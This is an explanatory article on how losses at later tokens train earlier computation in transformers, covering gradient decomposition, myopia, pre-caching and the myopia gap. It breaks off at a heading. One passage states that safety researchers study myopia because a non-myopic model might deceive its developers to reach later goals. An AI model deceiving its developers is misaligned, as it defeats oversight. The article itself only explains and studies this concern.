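# How later-token losses train earlier computation in transformers, and what happens when that gradient is blocked

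## How the loss at one token trains the computation at earlier tokens

A transformer language model is a neural network that predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each position in a training text, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts the network to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The computation at a late token uses the results of the computation at earlier tokens, so training on an error at the hundredth token also changes how the network processes the tenth.

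A trained language model's internal state at one token often contains information about later tokens, or about features of the text that are irrelevant to the very next token. Training may have put that information there because it helps with later predictions, or it may be a by-product of predicting the next token well. In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) tried to separate these two explanations by training models without the gradient that flows from the losses at later tokens to the computation at earlier ones.

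### How a transformer predicts the next token

A text is a sequence of tokens x₁, x₂, …, xₙ. At each position t in the sequence, the model estimates p(xₜ₊₁ | x₁ … xₜ), the probability of each possible next token given the tokens up to and including xₜ.

The model first replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers fixed by training. The vector has 768 entries in the smallest version of GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model that researchers still use for such experiments. The vector then passes through a stack of layers (12 in that model), each of which computes something from the vector and adds the result to it. The vector at one position after one layer is called a hidden state. Because layers add to the vector rather than replace it, researchers also call this running vector the residual stream. The model computes one column of hidden states per position, with the token's vector at the bottom.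 A final linear map uses the top state to compute a score for every token in the vocabulary (50,257 tokens for GPT-2). The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the sum of the results.

Each layer has an attention block and a feed-forward block. The feed-forward block processes each position separately, and attention is the only part of the network that moves information between positions.

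Attention needs three vectors per position, a query, a key and a value, and the layer gets them by multiplying the hidden state by three learned matrices. In the gloss that *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives, queries represent the current focus, keys the information to compare it against, and values the content to extract. To work out what position j reads, the layer takes the dot product of j's query with the key at each position i. That yields one score per position. After scaling the scores by a constant, the layer applies a softmax, which turns them into positive weights aⱼᵢ that sum to one. The output is the weighted average of the values:

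yⱼ = Σᵢ aⱼᵢ vᵢ

Suppose the query at position 3 has scaled scores of 2, 0 and 1 against the keys at positions 1, 2 and 3. The attention weights are then about 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24, so position 3 reads mostly from position 1. A layer runs several attention heads in parallel, each with its own matrices. It then mixes their outputs and adds the result to the hidden state at the query's position.

A model that could attend to the next token while predicting it would learn only to copy it. Language models therefore use causal attention, in which position j attends only to itself and earlier positions. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) describes the standard method, which adds minus infinity to the score of every later position before the softmax, so that those positions get a weight of exactly zero.

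### Loss, gradients and shared parameters

The loss at position j is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true next token:

ℓⱼ = −log p(xⱼ₊₁ | x₁ … xⱼ)

The cross-entropy loss is the average of this quantity over positions, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. A model that gives the true token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69 nats at that position, and one that gives it a probability of one in a hundred has a loss of 4.61. The exponential of the average loss is the perplexity, the number of equally likely tokens that would give the same loss. Guessing uniformly over GPT-2's vocabulary gives a loss of 10.82 nats, or a perplexity of 50,257. In *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis*, Monea, Godey and colleagues (2026) trained a standard transformer with 1.678 billion parameters that reached 2.458 nats on held-out text, or a perplexity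 of about 11.7. Differences between models are usually small on this scale. A gap of 0.1 nats means a perplexity about 10 percent higher.

Training lowers the loss by gradient descent. The gradient of the loss with respect to a parameter is the rate at which the loss rises as the parameter rises, and each training step moves every parameter slightly in the opposite direction. Backpropagation computes all these gradients at once. It starts at the loss and works backwards through the operations that produced it, multiplying at each one by how strongly the operation's output depends on its input (the chain rule). If a quantity influenced the loss by several routes, backpropagation adds up the contributions from each route.

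Transformers also use the same parameters at every position, so the matrices that process the fifth token also process the five-hundredth. Machine-learning researchers call this tying the weights across positions. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, emphasize that a training step based on the loss at one position therefore changes the computation at all of them.

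### The gradient as a triangular sum

With tied weights there is only one gradient per parameter, and it is hard to see which position's computation it concerns. Wu, Morris and Levine get around this with a bookkeeping device. Pretend that each position i has its own private copy θᵢ of all the parameters. (For one component no pretence is necessary: GPT-2 really does learn a separate vector for each position to mark where a token stands.)

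Which copies does the prediction at position j depend on? Certainly on θⱼ, which did the computing there. It also depends on θ₁ up to θⱼ₋₁, because attention at j reads hidden states that those copies produced. It cannot depend on θⱼ₊₁ or anything later, because of the causal mask. The total loss is therefore

L = ℓ₁(θ₁) + ℓ₂(θ₁, θ₂) + … + ℓₙ(θ₁, θ₂, …, θₙ)

Now drop the pretence and set all the copies equal to the one shared θ. The shared parameters influence the loss through every copy, and contributions by different routes add, so

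∇L = the sum, over all pairs with i ≤ j, of ∂ℓⱼ/∂θᵢ

Each term is the gradient of the loss at j with respect to the parameters as used at i. For three positions the terms fill half of a square:

| | Loss at position 1 | Loss at position 2 | Loss at position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters used at position 1 | ∂ℓ₁/∂θ₁ | ∂ℓ₂/∂θ₁ | ∂ℓ₃/∂θ₁ |
| Parameters used at position 2 | 0 | ∂ℓ₂/∂θ₂ | ∂ℓ₃/∂θ₂ |
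| Parameters used at position 3 | 0 | 0 | ∂ℓ₃/∂θ₃ |

The terms on the diagonal adjust each position's computation for the sake of its own prediction. The terms above the diagonal adjust the computation at one position for the sake of a prediction further on. Together those off-diagonal terms make up the later-token gradient. A sequence of n tokens has n terms of the first sort and n(n − 1)/2 of the second. At 64 tokens, the length Wu and his co-authors used in their language experiments, that is 64 against 2,016. (These are counts. An off-diagonal term may be tiny, and how large the terms are in practice is something one has to measure.)

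Two years later, Monea and colleagues wrote the same decomposition for cross-entropy loss, calling the diagonal part "prediction" and the rest "state". They also observed that both parts of the gradient go back through the same hidden states, so the vector at each position has to support a good prediction of the next token and also hold the information that later positions will use.

### How the signal crosses from one position to another

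An off-diagonal term, the gradient of the loss at position j with respect to the computation at an earlier position i, reaches i only through attention. Attention carries information from the hidden states at i forward to j, and the gradient returns along the same path. The model's predictions don't provide another path, because during training the input at each position is the true token, regardless of what the model predicted.

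The attention weights affect how much of the gradient at the output yⱼ reaches an earlier position i. Part of the gradient flows into the values. Since yⱼ is a weighted average of the values, the value at position i receives the gradient multiplied by the weight aⱼᵢ. In the numerical example above, the value at position 1 would get 0.67 of the gradient from position 3, and the value at position 2 would get 0.09. Another part flows into the keys. Raising the score of position i moves yⱼ towards vᵢ, so this part is proportional to aⱼᵢ(vᵢ − yⱼ). Both parts are zero if aⱼᵢ is zero. From the key and value at i, the gradient passes into the hidden state there and back through every layer that helped to produce it.

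The gradient can also pass through intermediate positions. Wu and colleagues write the full derivative as a sum over every increasing chain of positions. Four chains connect the loss at position 4 to the computation at position 1: one direct, one through position 2, one through position 3, and one through both. Each step in a chain requires its own attention layer, so a model with a single attention layer has only the direct route.

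The induction head, a well-known circuit, illustrates what such a signal can build. It lets a model continue a repeated phrase. If a rare name was followed by a certain word, the model predicts that word when the name recurs. This requires two attention layers. At every position, a head in the first layer records the previous token. When the name recurs, a head in the second layer attends to a position whose record matches the current token and copies the token there. The record is of limited use at the position where it is made. It is mainly useful later, possibly hundreds of tokens later, and the loss at that point can reinforce it only through an off-diagonal term.

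Some parameters receive no later-token gradient. In the last layer, no other position reads the output of the attention operation or of the feed-forward block that follows it. The feed-forward block, the query matrices and the matrix that mixes the attention heads therefore affect only the position's own prediction. The same is true of the final map from hidden state to token scores, which is why Monea and his co-authors leave it out when they measure gradients. Parameters in earlier layers receive gradients from both the position's own loss and later-token losses. So do the last layer's key and value matrices, if one counts them as belonging to the position that is read.

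Before the formal derivation, janus (2023) argued in *How LLMs are and are not myopic*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, that because gradients flow through attention, training directly optimizes past computation to be useful to the later computation that attends to it. In a comment on the post, Caspar Oesterheld illustrated the idea with a simpler model that has no attention. The data come in triplets (x, z₁, z₂). A component f turns x into an internal representation, g₁ predicts z₁ from that representation, and g₂ predicts z₂ from the representation and the true z₁. The loss on z₁ trains f and g₁, and the loss on z₂ trains f and g₂, so g₁ gets no signal from the second task. Because both losses train f, it may have to give up accuracy on one task to gain accuracy on the other if it is small. In a transformer, the lower layers at an early position correspond to f, and the top layers at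 that position correspond to g₁.

### A two-position example

The decomposition is easy to check by hand in a model with two positions and a single shared parameter a. Let the hidden states be

h₁ = a·x₁ and h₂ = a·x₂

The prediction at the first position is h₁. The prediction at the second is h₂ + c·h₁, where c stands in for attention by setting how much h₁ contributes. To keep the arithmetic simple, the loss at each position is half the squared error instead of cross-entropy, so its derivative with respect to the prediction is the error. In this example, x₁ = x₂ = 1, c is fixed at 1, and the targets are 0 and 3.

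The example starts at a = 1, where both hidden states equal 1 and the predictions are 1 and 2. The first prediction is 1 too high and the second is 1 too low, so each position has a loss of ½.

Now give each position its own copy of the parameter, a₁ and a₂. There are three gradients:

- ∂ℓ₁/∂a₁ = (1 − 0)·x₁ = +1, from the first loss to the first position's computation;
- ∂ℓ₂/∂a₂ = (2 − 3)·x₂ = −1, from the second loss to the second position's computation;
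- ∂ℓ₂/∂a₁ = (2 − 3)·c·x₁ = −1, from the second loss back to the first position's computation.

The two own-position gradients cancel. A training rule that used only those would find nothing to change and would leave a at 1. The full gradient also contains the later-token term, and comes to +1 − 1 − 1 = −1. Gradient descent therefore raises a. (Differentiating the total loss ½a² + ½(2a − 3)² directly gives −1 at a = 1 as well, as it should.)

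With a step size of 0.1, a goes to 1.1. The loss at the first position rises from 0.5 to 0.605, the loss at the second falls from 0.5 to 0.32, and the total drops from 1 to 0.925. Ordinary training has made the first prediction worse because doing so reduced the second loss by a larger amount. The objective is an unweighted sum of the two losses, so the gradient with respect to a includes its effect on both.

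Weight tying matters here too. If a₁ and a₂ were separate parameters, the full gradient would be +1 − 1 = 0 on a₁ and −1 on a₂, so the first training step would change only the second position's computation. Because both positions share one a, the step changes both. A trained transformer may therefore compute something at a position because doing so reduced losses through other positions, even if it helped neither the loss at that position nor any later loss that reads from it.

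### What keys and values are for

People usually describe attention from the perspective of the attending position, whose query is good if it retrieves something helpful from the keys and values of the past. One can equally well describe it from the perspective of the position being attended to. That position's key and value are good if they help the queries that interact with them, and all of those queries except the position's own come later.

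A position's query acts directly only at that position, while its key and value also act at every later position in the window. In a window of n tokens, that is an average of (n − 1)/2 later positions, or roughly a thousand when n is 2,048. This count somewhat overstates the asymmetry, because each position's attention weights sum to one across itself and all earlier positions. If every position in the 2,048-token window spread its attention evenly, position 100 would give itself a weight of 0.01 and receive a total weight of about 3 from later positions. The balance shifts only near the end of the window, and no later position attends to the last one.

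A position also has little to gain from attending to itself. Its hidden state reaches the feed-forward block anyway, because layers add to the residual stream rather than replace what is there. If an attention layer could use only the current position, the softmax would always give that position a weight of one, and the layer would only multiply the hidden state by a fixed matrix. Attention is the only part of the layer that can bring in information from other positions.

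Trained models do not behave quite as this argument suggests. *Exclusive Self Attention* (Zhai, 2026) examined a 1.3-billion-parameter model on sequences of 2,048 tokens and found that positions give themselves fairly high attention weights. The attention output also tended to point in the same direction as the position's own value vector, increasingly so in higher layers. Zhai considers this a waste of capacity and tested the idea by subtracting from each attention output its component along the position's own value vector. This lowered training and validation loss at all three model sizes tried, from 0.7 to 2.7 billion parameters, and the improvement grew with sequence length. The average score on eight standard benchmarks rose by 0.26 percentage points at the smallest size and by 1.36 at the largest.

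Removing self-reading didn't hurt performance, which suggests that it isn't essential. The test isn't perfectly clean, because the subtraction also discards anything from other positions that lies in the same direction. The weight a position gives itself may also sometimes serve as a harmless default when a head finds nothing useful to read, a possibility Zhai raises for the modified models. Still, the result fits the view that keys and values are most useful to later positions.

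What it means to remove the later-token gradient depends on which position the key and value matrices are assigned to. When position j reads from position i, Monea and his co-authors count making i's key and value as part of the computation at i. Wu, Morris and Levine treat a transformer as passing hidden states from one position to another, and assign the key and value matrices to j. With tied weights, the full gradient is the same under both conventions, but it is divided differently into diagonal and off-diagonal terms. Under the second convention, losses at later positions still train the key and value matrices after every off-diagonal term is removed.

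## Three meanings of "myopic" for a language model

People often call next-token training myopic, or short-sighted, because the loss at each position scores a single token. AI safety researchers became interested in the idea because a myopic system might have no reason to deceive its developers now to reach a later goal. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* points out that the word covers three properties. A model with cognitive myopia computes nothing about the future. A model with prediction myopia devotes all its computation at each position to the prediction due there. A consequence-blind model produces its outputs without regard to their effects.

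Ordinary pretraining on human text encourages only consequence-blindness. The later-token gradient rules out prediction myopia and is irrelevant to the other two meanings. These claims are about what training rewards. According to the post, a trained network may not have the properties its training goal suggests.

### Forecasting for the sake of the next token

The right prediction for the next token often depends on what comes after it. In the post's chess example, predicting a good player's next move involves working out how the opponent would reply. A simpler example is choosing between "a" and "an". Suppose a sentence is about to name a piece of fruit, which is an apple with probability 0.7 and a pear with probability 0.3. The best probability for "an" is then 0.7, and the obvious way to compute it is to predict the noun first.

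The loss on the article alone rewards this forecast. This reward is a diagonal term in the triangular sum, so it would remain if we removed every later-token term. Pretraining therefore discourages cognitive myopia even without the later-token gradient.

*How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (2026) used a linear probe to look for such forecasts. The probe used the hidden state at the position where the model chooses between "a" and "an" to estimate what the model would predict one step later. In late layers, the probe's top five predictions included the word that followed the article up to about 90 percent of the time, well above the rate for matched random tokens. A probe can find information that the model doesn't use, so this figure alone doesn't show that the forecast determines the article. Research on planned rhymes looks for the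 same ability over longer stretches of text.

### Computation that serves later predictions

Ordinary training rewards computation that improves accuracy over the whole sequence, because of the later-token gradient. If training adjusted each position's computation only for that position's own loss, prediction myopia would naturally result.

People disagree about how much this matters. In *Simulator framing and confusions about LLMs*, Beth Barnes wrote that the output tokens are myopic even though training shapes early activations to help later predictions, and guessed that the effect on the early outputs is small. A commenter, porby, was not very concerned about this departure from myopia, because each prediction is still trained on its own loss and often can't shift much to help a later one without getting worse. Someone replied that a model may reach a lower total loss by devoting only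 part of its capacity to the current token and using the rest to prepare for later ones. porby accepted this but added that the predictions should still stay unbiased.

A prediction can be unbiased and still be less accurate than it could be. Where it rains on 30 percent of days, a forecaster who announces a 30 percent chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but one who studied the pressure charts would do better. If training sacrifices accuracy at the present token, it does so by leaving out some of the computation that would improve the prediction, rather than by biasing it.

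### Ignoring the effects of outputs

During pretraining the text already exists, so the model's output cannot make the rest of it easier to predict. Suppose two next tokens are equally likely, and one of them usually leads to very predictable text. If the model gives each a probability of 0.5, its average loss on that prediction is 0.693 nats. If it instead gives 0.6 to the token that leads to predictable text and 0.4 to the other, the average loss rises to 0.714 nats. The loss on later tokens doesn't fall to compensate, because the model's prediction doesn't change the later text.

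Caspar Oesterheld's toy model, in which an encoder f feeds two predictors g₁ and g₂, extends the point to shared computation. Suppose that z₂ is always 0 when z₁ is 0, but depends on x in a complicated way when z₁ is 1. A system whose output determined what happened next could make its second task trivial by always producing 0. But in training, z₁ and z₂ are both fixed by the data and g₂ receives the true z₁, so the second loss doesn't depend on what g₁ predicts. Training therefore pushes f to encode x in a way that helps both predictions, but not to change g₁'s output for the sake of the second. Hiding information for g₂ in g₁'s output wouldn't help either. If z₁ is the tenth Fibonacci number, 55, a prediction of 55.0000000000034 could in principle pass on the ninth, 34, which g₂ could add to 55 to get the eleventh. But g₂ never receives that prediction, and the extra decimals only increase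 the first loss. As Oesterheld notes in the comments on *How LLMs are and are not myopic*, this depends on the use of true data. If g₂ received g₁'s own output during training, f would also be trained to make that output useful for the second task.

The same condition limits consequence-blindness in practice. The condition partly fails when the training data include text that language models wrote, because the data then depend on how similar models behave. Reinforcement learning, which developers commonly apply after pretraining, removes the condition because the model's own outputs become its later inputs and the reward depends on their consequences.

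### Why a model might give up accuracy now

The post says that a model "can and will" sacrifice accuracy on the next token for accuracy further on. Written out, the argument has these premises:

1. Later positions read the hidden states at earlier ones, so the computation that produces those states affects several predictions at once.
2. That computation has limited capacity. A column has a fixed number of layers and a fixed vector size, and space that goes to one feature is not available for another.
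3. Training minimises the sum of the losses at all positions.
4. Some of the features that would most help later predictions are not the ones that would most help the present prediction.

The model with the lowest total loss will therefore make somewhat worse predictions at some positions when this reduces the loss at later positions by more.

For example, suppose a column has room for one more feature. Feature A would lower the present loss by 0.05 nats. Feature B would not affect the present loss but would lower the loss at each of three later positions by 0.03 nats, or 0.09 in total. The model with the lowest total loss therefore contains B, and its present loss is 0.05 nats higher than it would be with A.

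The post doesn't state the fourth premise, but its conclusion depends on it. If a single feature improved both present and later predictions, there would be no tradeoff between them. The first three premises follow from how transformers work and are trained, but the fourth is an empirical claim about language and most needs testing.

The post also predicts, more boldly, that at easy tokens a model will spend most of its computation preparing for later ones, and that if a hard problem is coming up, the model will work on it throughout the tokens in between. The premises do not establish this much, because they give the direction of the effect but not its size. They also describe the best possible model, which gradient descent may not find.

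### Whether unlimited capacity would end the trade-off

In the comments, David Krueger asked whether the sacrifice would happen even with infinite capacity. Oesterheld answered that it would not, and that he did not think janus was claiming otherwise. In the example above, a column with room for both features would reduce the loss by 0.14 nats without any sacrifice.

This holds generally. The expected loss at a position cannot fall below the entropy of the next token given the text so far, which is the uncertainty that would remain even for a perfect predictor. A model with unlimited capacity could reach that floor at every position with the same parameters, so that

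min Σⱼ ℓⱼ(θ) = Σⱼ min ℓⱼ(θ)

where each minimum is over all settings of θ. With limited capacity the left side is usually larger, because no one setting is best for every position.

A model that stopped sacrificing its present prediction for later ones might still prepare for later tokens. Wu and colleagues use the term pre-caching for computing a feature that is irrelevant to the present prediction in order to help at later positions. A model with spare capacity could do this without making its present prediction worse. It could also skip pre-caching and compute what it needs at each position from the earlier tokens. So evidence that a model prepares for later tokens is not enough to show that it sacrifices its present prediction to do so.

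The sacrifice might shrink as models grow, even though in the post's informal training runs, blocking the later-token gradient hurt performance more in larger models. That drop in performance includes everything later predictions lose when earlier positions no longer prepare for them, and a larger model may prepare more while sacrificing less.

### Does the Eiffel Tower example show pre-caching?

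*How LLMs are and are not myopic* cites factual recall as evidence that models do computation for later tokens. When a model reads "The Eiffel Tower", it immediately begins to retrieve information such as the tower's location. According to the post, this information is useless for predicting the next token, "which is almost certainly 'is'", so the retrieval serves later predictions.

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) reported this finding in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, using the Space Needle in Seattle as their example. They had GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, complete 1,000 factual statements. Adding noise to the token vectors of the subject's name lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. They then restored individual hidden states to their original values while leaving the noise in place. Restoring the state at the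 last token of the name, at layer 15 of 48, recovered 8.7 points. At that token, restoring the contribution of the feed-forward blocks recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, examined what the state at the name contains. They converted it into scores over the vocabulary and measured what share of the top 50 tokens were words associated with the subject on Wikipedia. The share was close to 50 percent in the upper layers of GPT-2 XL and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J. It was 4 percent in GPT-2 XL and 12 percent in GPT-J when they used the average of the name's initial token vectors instead. Preventing the last position from attending to the name in the middle and upper layers cut the probability of the right answer by up to 60 percent.

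Work on newer models partly supports this. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, froze the representation of the name at a given layer and checked whether the model still answered correctly. On average, 4.6 of 32 layers were enough in Llama 3.1 8B, and 8.0 of 36 in Qwen3 8B. But most of their prompts put the question before the name, as in "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", so the fact to retrieve was already specified when the model reached the name. These prompts are therefore a poor test of whether the model retrieves facts in advance.

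In *Relation Before Entity*, Agarwal (2026) replaced the hidden state at one name with the state from another, such as "Japan" for "France". In early and middle layers of four open models, this changed the answer to match the new name in 90 to 100 percent of cases. In the earliest layers, though, the state contains little more than the word itself, so a swap there shows that the country's identity is available, but not that the model has already retrieved its capital.

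Some retrieval also happens at positions other than the name. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) finds that models use two parallel routes for most questions that specify a year. One route runs through the last token of the name. In the other, the final position reads the year directly, and its own feed-forward blocks favour the answer that fits.

So models do at least some of their fact retrieval at names. This is pre-caching if losses at later tokens trained them to do it. Those losses may well have, since questions about a name usually come after it, and every later position can reuse a fact once it has been retrieved.

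The facts may also help with the next token. "Is" is a common continuation of "The Eiffel Tower", but so are "in", "was" and a comma, and facts about the tower affect how likely each one is. Some of the tokens that Geva and colleagues decoded look like direct continuations, such as "2" and "3" for "Iron Man", as in the film titles, and "Audio" for "Chromecast", as in the product name. Rofin and colleagues count a feature as useless for next-token prediction only if some optimal predictor does not use it. By that standard, the tower's location is useful at the name if it changes the next-token probabilities at all.

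Tied weights are another possible explanation. In a photo caption such as "Eiffel Tower Paris", the location comes right after the name, so the loss on that token directly trains the model to retrieve the location at the name. Because the same parameters process every occurrence of the name, the model tends to retrieve the location in other sentences too, even where it doesn't help. Rofin et al. call this circuit sharing.

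Meng's experiments cannot distinguish between these explanations because they show where a finished model keeps information and what that information affects, but not which losses caused the model to compute it. A more direct test would be to train a second model without the later-token gradient and see whether it still retrieves facts at names. If it did, later losses would not be necessary to explain the retrieval.

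## Pre-caching, breadcrumbs and the myopia gap

Factual recall is one case of the more general puzzle of why hidden states contain information about much more than the next token. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024) gives an unusually clean example, using data from an artificial process that moves between unobserved conditions. An ideal observer would keep a running estimate of how likely each condition is. Two of these estimates can imply the same odds for the next token but different odds for later tokens, so a model that only had to predict the next token could discard the difference. Yet the residual stream represented the observer's estimates linearly, even where the set of possible estimates formed a fractal.

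Later positions can read this information, but that doesn't show that training put it there for them.

### Two explanations

Wu and colleagues name two possibilities. In *pre-caching*, the model computes features for the sake of later positions. In *breadcrumbs*, the features that most help the present prediction are also the ones that most help later, so later positions simply reuse them. Only pre-caching needs a training signal from later losses, so the distinction doesn't depend on whether a network has intentions.

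A toy task from Rofin and colleagues is a clear example of pre-caching. The first half of each sequence consists of random tokens, and the second half repeats whichever token most often followed "A" in the first half. If the first half is C A B A B D A C, then B followed "A" twice and C once, so the second half is all Bs. In the first half, the model can't do better than a uniform guess about the next token. Marking each position where the preceding token was "A" doesn't improve those guesses, but the model can use the marks to predict the second half.

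The choice between "a" and "an" is a clear case of breadcrumbs, because a forecast of the coming noun is useful immediately. *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* tested whether models use the noun's sound. The study found a direction in the space of token vectors that separates words starting with a vowel sound from words starting with a consonant sound. It correctly sorted nearly all the words whose spelling is misleading, such as "hour" and "university". The researchers then made up 500 token vectors, varied each one only along this direction, and used it as the noun in a Chinese sentence to be translated into English. In all three models, moving the vector towards the vowel side shifted the prediction from "a" towards "an". Further analysis found that the models get the sound from their forecast of the noun, and the next position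 can then use that forecast too.

Planned rhymes fall somewhere in between. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, count a model as planning if an internal representation causes a specific later word and also shapes the text before it so that the word fits. They studied Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. In the models that plan, features for a word such as "accountant" cause the output "an". In rhyming couplets, models often identified the rhyme ahead of time but seldom planned far ahead. By their definition, a plan always affects some earlier output, so it has some use before the planned word arrives. But if the rhyme is eight tokens away, knowing it may barely change the odds for the next word while nearly settling the rhyming word itself. The present loss would then reward the feature only a little, much less than a later loss would. If the model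 has limited capacity, the present loss alone might favour some other feature.

A feature can therefore be partly pre-caching and partly breadcrumbs. For this reason, Wu and colleagues define the myopia gap, which compares the best possible model with the best model that doesn't trade accuracy on the current prediction for accuracy on later ones.

### Myopia with separate weights

The definition is simplest if each position i has its own parameters θᵢ. A set of parameters θ̃₁, …, θ̃ₙ is myopic if, for every i,

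θ̃ᵢ minimises ℓᵢ(θ̃₁, …, θ̃ᵢ₋₁, θᵢ) over all settings of θᵢ

One can find such a model position by position, by choosing θ̃₁ to minimise the first loss alone, freezing it, then choosing θ̃₂ to minimise the second loss given θ̃₁, and so on to the last position. Later positions can read everything that earlier positions computed, but their losses don't affect that computation.

The *myopia gap* is the total loss of the best myopic model minus the total loss of the best unrestricted model. It can't be negative, because the unrestricted models include every myopic model.

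In the two-position example, the losses with separate parameters are

ℓ₁ = ½a₁² and ℓ₂ = ½(a₁ + a₂ − 3)²

The myopic solution is a₁ = 0 and then a₂ = 3. Both losses are zero, so the gap is zero. The model can do all of the second position's computation at that position, without preparing anything at the first.

Suppose that neither parameter may exceed 2, as a crude stand-in for limited capacity. The myopic solution becomes a₁ = 0 and a₂ = 2, with losses of 0 and 0.5. The unrestricted optimum is a₁ = 0.5 and a₂ = 2, with losses of 0.125 at each position and 0.25 in total. The gap is therefore 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25. A slightly worse prediction at the first position now lowers the total loss, because the second position can no longer reach its target alone.

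### Myopia with tied weights

Real transformers use the same θ at every position, but we can't define myopia for them by keeping the condition above and requiring all the θ̃ᵢ to be equal. The shared θ would then have to minimise ℓᵢ(θ, …, θ) for each i. Since changing θ also changes the computation at every earlier position, θ would be chosen partly for how that earlier computation helps position i, which a myopic definition should rule out.

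In the example, the second loss becomes ½(2a − 3)², which is smallest at a = 1.5. Half of the prediction there comes from the first position's hidden state, which the second loss has raised to 1.5. This conflicts with the first loss, which is smallest at a = 0. Adding the two losses to get a compromise doesn't help, because the sum is the ordinary training objective.

Wu and colleagues instead separate the past from the present. One copy of the parameters, θ̃, produces all the past hidden states and stays fixed. The other copy, θ, does the present computation at every position. A tied model is myopic if

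θ̃ minimises Σᵢ ℓᵢ(θ̃, …, θ̃, θ) over all settings of θ

The parameters θ̃ appear on both sides, so they must be the best present setting for the past that they themselves produce.

For the example, the quantity to minimise is ½a² + ½(ã + a − 3)², where ã is the fixed parameter used for the past. The best present setting is a = (3 − ã)/2. If the past uses 1.2, the best present setting is 0.9. If the past then uses 0.9, the best present setting is 1.05, then 0.975, and so on, closing in on 1. At a = 1 past and present agree, so that is the myopic solution. (It is also the value at which the two own-position gradients cancelled.)

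The unrestricted optimum minimises ½a² + ½(2a − 3)². The derivative is 5a − 6, so a = 1.2.

| | Past parameter | Present parameter | Loss at position 1 | Loss at position 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic solution | 1 | 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 1.00 |
| Unrestricted optimum | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.720 | 0.180 | 0.90 |
| Best present setting, past held at 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.405 | 0.405 | 0.81 |

The myopia gap is 1.00 − 0.90 = 0.10. It was zero with separate, uncapped parameters, so the limit on capacity here comes from sharing a single parameter. The myopic solution still compromises between the two positions, because both use the same a, but it gives no weight to the first hidden state's effect on the second loss.

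A tied myopic solution doesn't always exist. Suppose the second position subtracts twice the first hidden state instead of adding it, so that c, the stand-in for attention, is −2. The best present setting is then always 1.5 more than the past setting, so the two can never be equal. Wu and colleagues rule this out with a condition they call forward bias, which roughly requires the loss to depend more on the parameters doing the present computation than on those that produced the past. In the example, the condition is 2 + c > 0. They consider forward bias plausible for transformers because the past affects a prediction only through attention, while the present computation also uses the feed-forward blocks.

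### What the gap counts as pre-caching

Formally, the breadcrumbs hypothesis is that the myopia gap is small. If the gap isn't small, Wu and colleagues say the model is pre-caching. This definition is workable, but it doesn't quite match the informal one.

Any compromise between present and later losses contributes to the myopia gap, even if the model has no separate feature that is irrelevant to the present. The two-position model has only one number, and training sets it to 1.2 instead of 1, which is enough to produce a gap.

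The gap can also miss pre-caching that doesn't raise the present loss. If a column has room for both features from the earlier example, A (useful now) and B (useful only later), a model with both has the same present loss as a model with A alone. Both models therefore satisfy the definition of myopia, which requires only that no other setting gives a lower present loss. The best myopic model includes B, so the gap is zero even though the model computes a feature that doesn't help the present prediction.

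(In practice, a model trained without later-token gradients has no particular reason to find B. The measured difference between two trained models may then be larger than the gap as defined. The proofs in Wu and colleagues' paper avoid ties of this kind by assuming that each loss has a unique minimum, which real networks don't satisfy.)

### What the present gains and the future loses

In the tied example, moving from the unrestricted optimum to the myopic solution lowers the first loss by 0.22 and raises the second by 0.32, for a net myopia gap of 0.10.

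For models with separate weights, Wu and colleagues split the gap exactly into two terms. The *myopia bonus* is the change in loss at the present position, and the *myopia malus* is the change in loss at future positions. In the capped example, myopia lowers the first position's loss from 0.125 to 0, so the bonus is −0.125. It raises the second position's loss from 0.125 to 0.5, so the malus is +0.375. The two terms add up to the gap of 0.25.

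For longer sequences, start from the unrestricted optimum and make one position myopic at a time, working from left to right. After each step, choose the parameters at all later positions afresh so that they do as well as possible with the new past. Step i changes the total loss by

cᵢ + dᵢ

where cᵢ is the change in the loss at position i and dᵢ is the change in all the losses after it. The term cᵢ can't be positive, because the myopic setting is by definition the best one for ℓᵢ given that past. The sum cᵢ + dᵢ can't be negative, because the setting it replaces was the best one for the total. It follows that dᵢ is never negative. After the last step every position is myopic, so the gap is the sum of all the cᵢ and dᵢ.

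A small gap can therefore come from two small terms or from two large ones that nearly cancel. If the column has room for only one of A and B, the unrestricted optimum contains B whenever B lowers the total loss more than A does, while the myopic model contains A.

| Value of A to the present prediction | Value of B to later predictions | Bonus | Malus | Myopia gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.09 | −0.05 | +0.09 | 0.04 |
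| 0.01 | 0.02 | −0.01 | +0.02 | 0.01 |
| 0.50 | 0.51 | −0.50 | +0.51 | 0.01 |
| 0.01 | 0.51 | −0.01 | +0.51 | 0.50 |

The myopia gap measures how much worse a model's total loss would be without pre-caching. The bonus is needed to measure how much accuracy the model sacrifices at the present token. A model with a gap of 0.01 may give up almost nothing at the present token, or it may give up half a nat, a very large amount in language modelling, and gain back slightly more than that on later tokens. Wu and colleagues describe the second kind of model as "committing significant resources to pre-caching", although its small gap supports breadcrumbs under the formal definition.

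Estimating the bonus takes a lot of compute. Each step requires finding the best parameters for all the remaining positions, which in practice means a full training run. For sequences of 64 tokens, this requires dozens of runs.

### The local myopia bonus

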